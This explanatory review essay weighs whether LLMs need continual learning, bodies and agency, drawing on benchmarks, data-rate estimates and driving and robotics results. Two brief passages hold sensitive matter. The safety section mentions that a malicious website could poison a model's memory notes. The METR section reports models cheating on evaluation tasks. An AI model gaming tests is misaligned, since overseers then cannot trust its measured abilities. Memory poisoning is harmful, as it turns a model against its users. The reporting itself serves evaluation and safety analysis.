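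The other results of Behrouz and colleagues are similarly encouraging but limited. The method solved 80% of a set of visual puzzles, compared with 72.5% for SEAL, but the test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had already filtered out unsolvable ones. On competition mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 73.8% to 79.2% on one problem set and from 68.1% to 69.0% on another. Without the added weights, which are supposed to make room for new learning, the model still scored 78.2% on the first set, so they contributed only one point there.

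### Lasting changes and their costs

The methods differ most in whether anything remains when the session ends.

| Method | What changes | When | After the session | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in old data | all weights | when the developer retrains | stays | a training run and an archive of old data |
| LoRA | small added set | when someone trains it | stays while attached | limited room for change |
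| Titans | memory network | while reading | starts afresh | loss of detail |
| HOPE | blocks at several speeds | at fixed intervals | can stay in the slow blocks | a changed design and further pretraining |
| Training while reading | part of the last quarter of the network | every 1,000 tokens | starts afresh | more complicated pretraining |
| Doc-to-LoRA | an adapter | after reading a document | stays while attached | training a second network first |
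| Sleep phase | small sets added to slower blocks | in scheduled pauses | stays | many trial training runs and a growing model |

Lasting changes to a model can be stored in weights that all users share or in separate weights for each user. If the weights are shared, one user's private information could affect what the model tells another. Separate weights avoid this, but the provider can then no longer process everyone's requests with exactly the same network, and sharing that network is what makes LLMs cheap to run. LoRA reduces the cost problem because the large base model stays the same for everyone.

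Most companies use the more cautious methods in the table. In January 2026, the publication Transformer reported that Google let its business customers adapt Gemini with LoRA. Some products go further and learn from use. In September 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor announced that it was training its autocomplete model on whether users accepted the model's suggestions, and that it released new versions throughout the day. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

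Cursor's system improves after release by changing its weights, so in a sense it learns continually. But it practises one narrow skill, and the company runs the training and chose its goal and feedback signal. The system learns what programmers in general want rather than one author's style. Social media feeds have adapted to their users for years in a similarly narrow way.

### What would count as solving it

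Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thinks the excitement about Nested Learning is overdone. He told the publication Transformer that the idea was not new and that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". In his view, people still have to give such models neatly packaged data and decide which parts of the model should change and when. A system that learned like a person would collect its own data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add what it learned without losing old knowledge.

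Liu is right that the published tests don't show anything like this. HOPE's best results are for sorting short texts into categories. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) warns that many methods are described as the best at continual learning on the basis of such tests alone, and that they may not work as well elsewhere. The translation experiment is better evidence, but it covered two languages and the researchers supplied all the material. Two of Liu's requirements, though, are about agency rather than continual learning, since an apprentice who only does the exercises a teacher sets can still learn continually.

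It is hard to test whether a model improves with experience. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Asawa pointed out that remembering a fact doesn't show that a model will do better next time. Current LLMs have also been trained on much of the internet and many kinds of paid work, so it is difficult to find a task that is new to them. Asawa argued that a series of competition mathematics problems makes a poor test, because a model may solve the twentieth problem no better than the first if the earlier ones taught little that was relevant to it.

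Lampinen argues that researchers spent years on what turned out to be the wrong problems. The first was forgetting. A network that can no longer do an old task often still contains information about it, and retraining only the output layer can bring the skill back. Tasks also interfere less with each other in wide networks, because they tend to change different weights, and pretrained models forget less than models that start from random weights. The second problem was loss of plasticity, in which a network that has already learned a lot becomes worse at learning new things, but common techniques such as weight decay reduce it. Lampinen's best evidence is that LLMs already go through several very different stages of training, which could not produce working models if each stage wiped out the one before.

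Transformer is more pessimistic. It says catastrophic forgetting is as inevitable in LLMs as it was in the tiny networks of 35 years ago, and mentions some evidence that larger LLMs may forget more. Both views could be partly right. A larger model starts with higher scores, so its scores can drop more even if it retains more in total. Developers also plan their training stages carefully, often including a sample of old data in each, whereas a model learning from use would learn from whatever its users happened to give it. The success of staged training shows that forgetting is manageable under good conditions, but those conditions would be hard to maintain after release.

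What LLMs still do badly, according to Lampinen, is build on what they have learned. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may also come to understand the earlier ones better. One can express the first effect as a ratio. Let $n_k$ be the number of examples a newly released model needs to learn the $k$th skill in a series, and $n_k'$ the number it needs after learning the first $k-1$. Then

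$$T_k = \frac{n_k}{n_k'}.$$

If $T_k$ is 1, the earlier skills didn't help, and if it is below 1, they interfered. It should rise well above 1 for a person training in one profession. A model could remember everything and still have a $T_k$ of 1 throughout, accumulating skills without getting better at learning.

Lampinen sees two ways forward. One is to combine existing methods, so that the model writes notes, retrieves them when they are useful and later distils them into its weights. The main obstacles would then be practical, such as the cost of updating weights often or separately for each user. These obstacles should shrink as smaller models become capable of the same work. The other is to remove the sharp division between context and weights, which has no equivalent in brains and may itself be the problem. HOPE's range of update speeds is an early attempt to do this.

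A reader of Lampinen's post who has co-written a paper on the subject counts in-context learning, memory systems and weight changes as three levels of continual learning. That classification seems sensible for judging products. A fair test would give a model a long series of related jobs with feedback, and check whether it learned the later jobs faster and could still do the early ones. The same scoring would apply whether the model stored its experience in notes or in weights. But if some kinds of learning require weight changes, models that rely on notes would do badly on the later jobs.

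### Whether imitation can teach a model to learn

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that some learning requires changes to the weights, and that a model can't acquire a substitute for those changes by imitation. Pretraining is a form of imitation, since it teaches an LLM to continue text that people wrote. In his example, a transformer is trained to predict the moves of a reinforcement-learning program that is learning to play the Atari game Breakout. The program starts by playing at random and becomes an expert over a million rounds of updates. Byrnes asks whether the transformer, once its own weights stop changing, could reproduce the whole course of the program's improvement.

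An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could imitate a program that keeps learning, because it would discover the program's learning algorithm and run it. A real transformer would have to do the same using only its temporary internal activity, while the program it imitates has its own network and updates that network's weights a million times. Byrnes doesn't believe a transformer can contain a second large learning system in this way. He says the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out.

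This would mean that an LLM can imitate someone who has studied a new branch of mathematics for a month, since its training data contains plenty of writing by such people, but can't imitate the years-long process of building a field that nobody has written about. Byrnes distinguishes information, which notes can hold, from new ways of thinking. He argues that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, and that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

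One objection is that a transformer may be able to imitate learning on a small scale. In 2022 Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on records of reinforcement-learning programs as they improved. It then got better at new tasks of the same type by trial and error, without any change to its weights. Byrnes is reluctant to take this result at face value, and the tasks were much simpler than mastering a profession. He accepts that in-context learning can copy the effect of a few weight updates, so the disagreement is about how much more it can do. One experiment that could help settle this is to give a model a textbook on a field unlike anything in its training data, then ask it to criticise and extend the field. Byrnes expects the model to fail.

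Another reply is that instead of relying on imitation, a model could learn something in its context window, use it to write training text, and then train on that text. SEAL and context distillation already do this on a small scale. Byrnes answers that the lasting learning would then come from the code that updates the weights. This is consistent with his argument, but it means the argument applies only to models with fixed weights and doesn't rule out LLMs that learn continually. Byrnes also says he isn't claiming that LLMs can't become superintelligent.

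Other critics say his definition is too narrow, because a system that filled a database with the contents of a thousand unwritten textbooks and used them well would be learning by any ordinary standard. This is a good objection if the system could use them, which Byrnes doubts. Fixed weights clearly don't prevent all discovery, since LLMs have already produced new mathematics. Lampinen similarly argues that a mathematician may learn a new area more efficiently than an LLM, but the LLM can still find new results in it. Those discoveries mostly build on mathematics that was already in the training data, so they are weak evidence about whether a model could found a new field and keep developing it for decades.

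### Safety tests on a changing model

Developers test a model for dangerous behaviour before release, and the results apply to the weights they tested. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that if a model keeps learning afterwards, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore". Transformer notes that malicious users could easily make a model racist if every piece of feedback changed its weights. Liu adds that when several learning systems operate at once, it is difficult to tell which one caused a mistake.

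How serious this is depends on the method. Weights that reset with each text can't carry bad behaviour into the next session, though they could still change within a long one. A developer can remove a LoRA adapter and get back the exact model that passed the tests. A scheduled sleep phase gives developers a natural point to rerun the tests before the new weights go into use. Continuous updates offer no such point. If a million users each had separate weights, developers would have a million models to test.

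Even a model with fixed weights can behave differently after months of collecting notes in a memory file, and a malicious website or document may have influenced some of those notes. But people can read the notes and delete the bad ones. Nobody can yet read a weight update in the same way, so a developer would have to test the model's behaviour again to find out what the update had changed.

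## Judging whether models need a body

A model that kept learning after release would still learn mostly from text. Some researchers consider this reliance on text a more basic limit than fixed weights, because they believe a learner needs a body to understand the world.

The best-known of them is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he left Meta after 12 years and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI Labs, which builds world models instead of chatbots. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) advised people interested in human-level AI not to work on LLMs at all.

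In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that LLMs only track patterns in text, and that adding images doesn't solve this because the models still can't explore the world with a body. Popescu-Belis (2026) is more cautious in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, and thinks LLMs probably have no model of the physical world like a living creature's but may still understand language in their own way.

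These views combine several claims that could each be true independently of the others. Text may contain too little information about the world, and a learner may have to act as well as watch. LeCun adds that the method behind LLMs can't learn properly from sensory data, however much there is. An LLM can give every possible next token a probability because the number of tokens is limited. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and a network trained to predict each pixel produces a blurred average. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun proposes predicting only an abstract description of what comes next. For example, someone who drops a bottle can predict that it will fall and perhaps splash, but not where each drop will land.

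### Counting what a child sees

LeCun supports the claim about information with a calculation. In the version from *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a child's two optic nerves have 2 million fibres, each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, and the child is awake for 16,000 hours in its first four years:

$$2\times10^{6}\times 10\times 16{,}000\times 3{,}600 \approx 1.15\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes},$$

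or 1.15 petabytes. An LLM's training text, at 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, came to 0.02 petabytes. The ratio is 57, which LeCun rounded to 50.

In slides from September, LeCun (2025) cut the rate to one byte a second and raised the text to 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each. These changes gave the child 0.115 petabytes and the LLM 0.09, reducing the child's lead from 57-fold to 1.3-fold. He still concluded that a four-year-old has seen more data than an LLM.

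The lower rate is close to what biologists have measured. Live Science reports a calculation that 100,000 output cells in a guinea pig's retina send about 875,000 bits a second, or nearly 9 bits each. A human retina has about ten times as many and would send roughly 10 million bits a second. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* gives a median of 7.5 bits a second per cell. LeCun's original figure of 10 bytes, or 80 bits, is roughly ten times these per-cell rates.

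An essay on the forum LessWrong reworks the comparison, using the guinea pig study, which Byrnes had pointed out to its author. The author assumed 10 bits a second for each of a million fibres and added only 20% for the second eye, because both eyes see nearly the same scene. By age 12, after about 200 million waking seconds, a child has received

$$10^{6}\times10\times1.2\times2\times10^{8}=2.4\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}.$$

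For text, the author assumed 40 trillion tokens, about the largest training set that developers of open models have reported. A token has about four characters, and each character carries about one bit of information because most characters are easy to guess from the ones before them. The total is $1.6\times10^{14}$ bits, so the child's eyes have supplied about 15 times as much information as the text.

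Even this figure depends on measuring at the optic nerve. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* cites estimates by Zheng and Meister of 1.6 billion bits a second for the light receptors in one eye, and only 10 bits a second for actions such as speaking or typing. *The restless brain* puts the flow out of the retina at a million bits a second and into the visual cortex at 10,000. The table multiplies each rate by 200 million seconds.

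| Where one measures | Bits per second | Bits by age 12 | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light receptors of one eye | 1.6 billion | $3.2\times10^{17}$ | 2,000 times as much |
| Optic nerve, from guinea pig cells | 12 million | $2.4\times10^{15}$ | 15 times as much |
| Optic nerve, lower estimate | 1 million | $2\times10^{14}$ | about the same |
| Input to the visual cortex | 10,000 | $2\times10^{12}$ | 1/80 |
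| Behaviour | 10 | $2\times10^{9}$ | 1/80,000 |

None of these ratios measures how much a child learns. A child watching leaves flicker takes in plenty of bits but learns almost nothing from them, and LeCun designed his system to discard such details.

Video isn't scarce either. LeCun's 2026 slides list a million hours of it as training data for V-JEPA 2, a world model that his team at Meta released in 2025. That is about 60 times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake. Yet LeCun still said in 2026 that no machine could do what a ten-year-old, or even a house cat, does in the physical world. If a child's senses give it an advantage, the amount of data can't fully explain it. A child also chooses where to look and moves things to see what happens, which recorded video doesn't allow.

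### People who can't see or hear

Patel objects to the idea that abundant sensory data makes people intelligent, because people born blind are not much less intelligent than others. Byrnes extends the objection to people who are both deaf and blind. He estimates from memory that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, and that sight and hearing together supply more than 99.5%. If so, a deafblind 12-year-old has received at most about a thirteenth as much information through the senses as the text corpus contains.

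A very different guess in the LessWrong essay is that hearing, touch and the sense of the body's position and balance might together add as much information as vision. If so, a blind child would still receive far more information than an LLM. Neither guess comes with a measurement.

Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far less than the 200 million words he allows for a hearing adult, yet are just as intelligent. This is less convincing, because sign languages are full languages, and a child in a signing family may see about as much language as a hearing child hears. Deaf children who get neither speech nor sign early in life often have lasting difficulties with language. Sharing a language with other people seems to matter more than hearing sound.

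Experiments show that people can learn a lot about the visible world without seeing it. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and they can draw causal conclusions about colours. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from early in life judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people did, but less strongly.

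Blind people's knowledge has gaps in the details. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another experiment, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but they didn't use colour to sort them into groups.

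Someone who believes in embodiment can reply that blind people have bodies. They touch and move things, feel hunger and pain, and live among people who respond to them. Their brains also adapt. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision responds to language, and this response may help them understand complicated sentences. Blindness therefore removes a great deal of data, but the brain can use the capacity that would have processed it for something else.

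The evidence about people who could never see or hear is weaker. Byrnes cites no study of them, and Helen Keller, the most famous deafblind person, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. The evidence about movement is better. In 2002 von Gontard and colleagues found average intelligence scores in children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that leaves many children too weak to ever walk. But these children can see, and can ask others to move things for them.

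The human cases make it unlikely that general intelligence requires sight, hearing or normal movement. They can't show that text alone is enough, because nobody has grown up with only text.

### What models know about the senses

Early LLMs were trained only on text, so researchers could test what they had learned from it about the senses. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, trained on text, and GPT-4, trained on text and images, to rate 4,442 words on 18 scales. The scales included how pleasant a word's meaning is and how much people experience what the word refers to by sight. The researchers then calculated how closely each model's ranking of the words matched people's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

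| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | above 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| How easy the thing is to picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median of the 11 sensory and movement scales | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Median of the 7 other scales | 0.64 | 0.77 |

GPT-4 improved most on the scales most closely related to sight, and the researchers suggest this is because it was trained on images. That is plausible, but OpenAI disclosed little about what else changed between the two models. A controlled test would compare two models that differed only in whether they were trained on images.

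Later models do much better at these ratings. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models on 751 nouns and 14 scales. The best scored within about 0.1 of the level of agreement between people, and larger models generally did better.

The results were very different when models had to come up with the associations themselves. Chlapanis and colleagues gave models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four things that came to mind for each. The researchers sorted the answers into sensations and movements, feelings and inner states, social matters, and mere word associations, then compared the mix for each noun with people's answers. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. In a second experiment, with other words and categories, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.92.

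Models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. They mentioned sensations and movements about as often as people, but for different nouns. Neither larger models nor training on images eliminated these differences. The models still contained some of the relevant knowledge, since Chlapanis and colleagues found patterns of activity inside two of them that corresponded to these categories. Strengthening a pattern produced more answers in the matching category.

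Similarly, the blind participants could name a fruit's colour but didn't sort by it. A learner can learn a sensory fact from language without it being one of the first things that come to mind. That could make a model's fiction less lifelike, but it doesn't show that the model would fail a task that explicitly required the fact.

### Questions that need eyes

It is easier for a model to know that hot coffee gives off visible steam than to find the steam in a photograph. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam above them. Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%.

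The 73% partly reflects the choice of questions. Some 58% of them include an image, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong. But the choice of so many image questions doesn't explain the whole result. Per question, models gave wrong answers at least

$$\frac{73/58}{27/42}\approx 2$$

times as often when there was an image as when there was only text.

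People had the opposite pattern. On a larger pool of candidate questions, they were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76%). On the questions in the final test, the models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and procedures. Extra reasoning didn't help much with vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for consistently correct answers fell by 42 percentage points on mathematics and procedures but by only 3 on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in models, using 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

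These weaknesses are shrinking quickly, though, without anyone having to give the models bodies. The strictest measure in *Humanity's First Exam* requires a model to answer four versions of a question correctly, four times each. On vision, scores by this measure rose from 74% for GPT-6 Astra to 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 31% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62% for Fable 5.2. A person born blind couldn't answer any of the questions about pictures, so a model that fails them lacks a useful ability but not necessarily general intelligence.

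### Learning to drive

A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, which comes to 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. According to the LessWrong essay, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's have driven 10 billion with a human supervising. Waymo's total is about 330,000 times the teenager's, and Tesla's is about 17 million times.

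Counting the teenager's childhood as training makes the ratios much smaller. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's total is 6.7 million hours, or about 70 times the 93,000 hours that a 16-year-old has been awake. Tesla's is 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times. Patel's estimate of a gap of at least 1,000 to 10,000 times therefore fits Tesla's fleet but not Waymo's road miles. Waymo has also trained its system on billions of simulated miles, and about three billion would reach the bottom of Patel's range.

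The companies may not have needed all those miles. Waymo's cars keep driving because they carry paying passengers, and the system learns little from most trips. Driverless cars must also meet a higher standard than new drivers, who crash far more often than experienced ones. No company could sell a driverless car that drove like a teenager after 20 hours of lessons.

Another likely cause is the size of the model. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most

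$$\frac{16\times10^{9}\times 8\ \text{bits}}{4\ \text{bits per parameter}} = 32\ \text{billion parameters},$$

even if the car's other software needs no memory at all. The brain has at least 3,000 times as many synapses. Like a small language model, a small driving model may need more data. In 2025 Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo reported that models for predicting traffic and planning a route through it improved along a power law, much as LLMs do. As compute grew, the best results came from increasing the model's size faster than the amount of data, which a company can't do for long if the model has to fit in a car.

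The models were trained on 500,000 hours of driving, only about five times as many hours as a 16-year-old has been awake. But they handled only part of driving, since they didn't have to recognise other vehicles in raw camera images.

Model size probably doesn't explain everything. A person uses only part of the brain to drive, and a car's network can apply one set of visual detectors across the whole image, so comparing their total sizes exaggerates the difference. Developers could test how much size matters by training a much larger model in a data centre on a fixed set of driving records. If it needed far less data than the onboard model to drive equally well in simulation, the limits of the car's computer would be a large part of the problem. A lack of learned simulators can't be the main cause, because both companies already train their systems in them.

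### Learning to use a robot's hands

Robots allow a more direct comparison, because a person can control the same machine. Patel points out that someone can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid remotely within hours. If a robot can do a job under remote control, its motors and cameras are good enough for that job, and the missing part is a program as capable as the operator. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, according to Patel, but robots still can't perform complex, open-ended tasks by themselves.

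If the operator needs five hours of practice, a million hours of demonstrations is 200,000 times as much. But the operator has also been using hands since birth. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, so a million hours is less than nine times a person's whole waking experience. The true gap must be larger than that, because the robots have had more experience than the person and still can't do what the person does.

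Ordinary video can replace some of the demonstrations. The Language Log blog post *AMI not AGI?* quotes the V-JEPA 2 researchers on their method. They trained the model first on internet video with no record of anyone's actions, and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Meta reported in 2025 that the model could then pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down in new surroundings 65% to 80% of the time.

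That greatly reduces the robot data needed, but the robot was still far less skilled than a person. A ten-year-old clearing a table rarely drops anything. The task takes many such actions in a row, and at 80% success per action, the chance of getting ten right is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

More robot data also seems to help. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist reported on GEN-0, a model trained on 270,000 hours of robots handling objects. Its errors fell along a power law as the training data increased. Small versions stopped benefiting from more data, while versions with 7 billion or more parameters kept improving. But robot data is much harder to get than text, because somebody has to record nearly all of it on purpose, whereas LLMs train mostly on text that people had already written for other reasons.

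### Which abilities depend on a body

LeCun's lectures give a rough idea of what LLMs can learn without bodies. In his 2024 slides, he listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as calculators among LLMs' weaknesses. By 2026 he was asking why AI could write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't clear a dinner table. LLMs had made this progress mostly through more training on text and on problems computers could check, so a body can't be necessary for high-level mathematics or programming.

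Models are clearly held back in physical skills by not having a body. Text describes the result of tying a knot much better than the finger movements, and a robot has to learn what its own motors do by using them. Video reduces the practice needed but hasn't replaced it. Models also can't learn facts that nobody has recorded, such as how one particular engine sounds just before it fails, but they may only need a microphone for that. AMI Labs itself expects to find customers in industry. An Airbus A380, for example, has 25,000 sensors, and a model could learn from those without being able to move anything.

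There is little evidence that physical experience would improve an LLM's other abilities. Adding pictures to the text didn't help entrants in the 2024 BabyLM contest, and training on images didn't make models' associations with abstract words more like people's. However, those experiments only tested learning from images, and a body also lets a learner choose what to try next. A program without a body can do some of this by running code or sending instructions to a laboratory.

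## Judging whether models can set and pursue goals

Running code or ordering a laboratory test helps a learner only if the learner picks a useful test. Picking one is part of agency, which includes at least three abilities: acting to gain information, staying on a long task, and choosing goals. Someone can be good at one and poor at another, like a student who designs clever experiments but never finishes a thesis. LLMs have improved at these three abilities at very different rates.

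### Acting to gain information

Dean's example of learning by acting was an infant who learns about gravity by dropping things. The infant decides what to drop, sees the result at once, and can change one thing at a time, trying a spoon, then a cup, then a feather. A model in pretraining can't choose the observation that would teach it the most. It learns by predicting the next word, which Dean had praised earlier in the conversation with Patel for letting a model "just learn from observations of the world".

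How much this costs depends on the problem. Suppose a machine's dial has 1,000 settings, and the machine works up to some setting and fails above it. Someone who can turn the dial starts in the middle and halves the remaining range with each test. Ten tests are enough, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Someone who can only read a log of random settings has to wait until both the highest working setting and the lowest failing one turn up, which takes on average

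$$\frac{1{,}000}{2} + 1{,}000 = 1{,}500\ \text{records},$$

or 150 times as many.

Unlike a random log, a text collection includes the results of experiments that people chose well, so an LLM can learn about gravity from Galileo without doing its own experiments. But it can't learn from that text why a particular new program crashes or what tends to follow from its own mistakes.

Early LLMs explored badly even in very simple settings. A standard test is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons. Each button pays out with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know. Say one pays 60% of the time and another 40%. A player who tries each once and then always presses the one with the better average has a $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$ chance of seeing the better button fail and the worse one pay. That player never goes back, because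 the better button's average stays at zero. A well-known remedy is to press the button with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average payout of button $i$ so far, $n_i$ is how often the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. The second term grows for neglected buttons until the player tries them again.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave such problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024). Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and was given a summary of each button's results instead of the raw history. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to have been keeping track of past results. In 2025 Pan, Xie and Wilson used a richer task, a game in which players combine elements such as fire and water to discover new ones. Most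 LLMs did worse than people, who favoured elements likely to lead to many further combinations. The exception was o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before acting.

### Games without instructions

The hardest widely used test of exploration has been ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the makers of the ARC grid puzzles. Players start without knowing the rules or the goal, so they have to try actions, work out what those actions do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public played the games first, and that people can solve all of them.

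The test scores players on how many actions they use compared with people, so a program can't do well by trying everything. When the test came out in March 2026, every frontier system scored below 1% (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, 2026). In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record. The ARC Prize team's explanation was that stronger reasoning had enabled more autonomous exploration (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% in November.

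GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on whether the harness preserved its reasoning between moves. The standard harness keeps only any notes the model writes. Other models also have gaps between their standard and best listed scores. The best listed scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The standard scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), except GPT-6 Astra's, which comes from ARC Prize's report on that model.

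| Model | Best listed score | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |

The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, considers a general-purpose setting fair if every customer can use it and nobody built it for the test. This seems right for a comparison with people, who don't lose their train of thought between moves. With its reasoning preserved between moves, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. The standard harness also tests whether a model writes down the right information.

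In its preserved-reasoning runs, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A frontier model that works out a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even once models could finish the games. With tools for writing code, Astra built up its understanding of one maze game in stages, much as an infant learns about a spoon. It started with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat and then a model of the moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

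There are reasons to be careful with this result. The human standard used to be the second-best tester on each level, and is now a median. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old standard depended too much on luck, but the change also made a perfect score easier to get. The games used for scoring aren't all public, but their style is familiar by now, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* counted over a million plays. Developers may have trained on similar games, and outsiders can't easily tell. Astra's best run also cost about $18,800, enough to pay people for nearly 1,500 attempts at ARC Prize's rate of $12.78 each.

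Smaller models often fail the games completely. Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7% of the static ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored only 2.55% on the games. A better harness can bring out some ability to explore, though the gap between these scores might suggest that exploring is separate from solving puzzles. The system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) runs a compressed open model on a single graphics card. It tests guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions and saves confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

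So the gap in exploration has closed in small, deterministic games with fixed rules and a definite end, without any change to the weights during play. A laboratory is much harder to explore because results are noisy and every test costs money.

### Measuring how long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures staying power by the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Length means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent runs for. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The agent gets six attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve for its chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

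$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and $\beta$ sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, tasks must be a quarter as long as $h$ for the agent to succeed 80% of the time.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern doesn't fit an agent that has the same small chance of losing track of its task in every hour of work. GPT-5's horizon reflected which kinds of task it could do at least as much as how long it could stay on task.

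METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

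These figures are much less certain than they sound. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's previous set took people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that estimates above that length were unreliable. According to METR (2026), the choice of tasks alone could often make an estimate too high or too low by a factor of two. Cheating by the models also added uncertainty. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of the three robust.

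Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the coming doublings are no harder than the past ones, extending METR's trend from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year would take 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months.

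METR's older tasks were also tidier than most jobs. They came with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and the people whose completion times served as the baseline had no more background than a new employee. METR found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models that lead its index of capabilities.

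### Running a business

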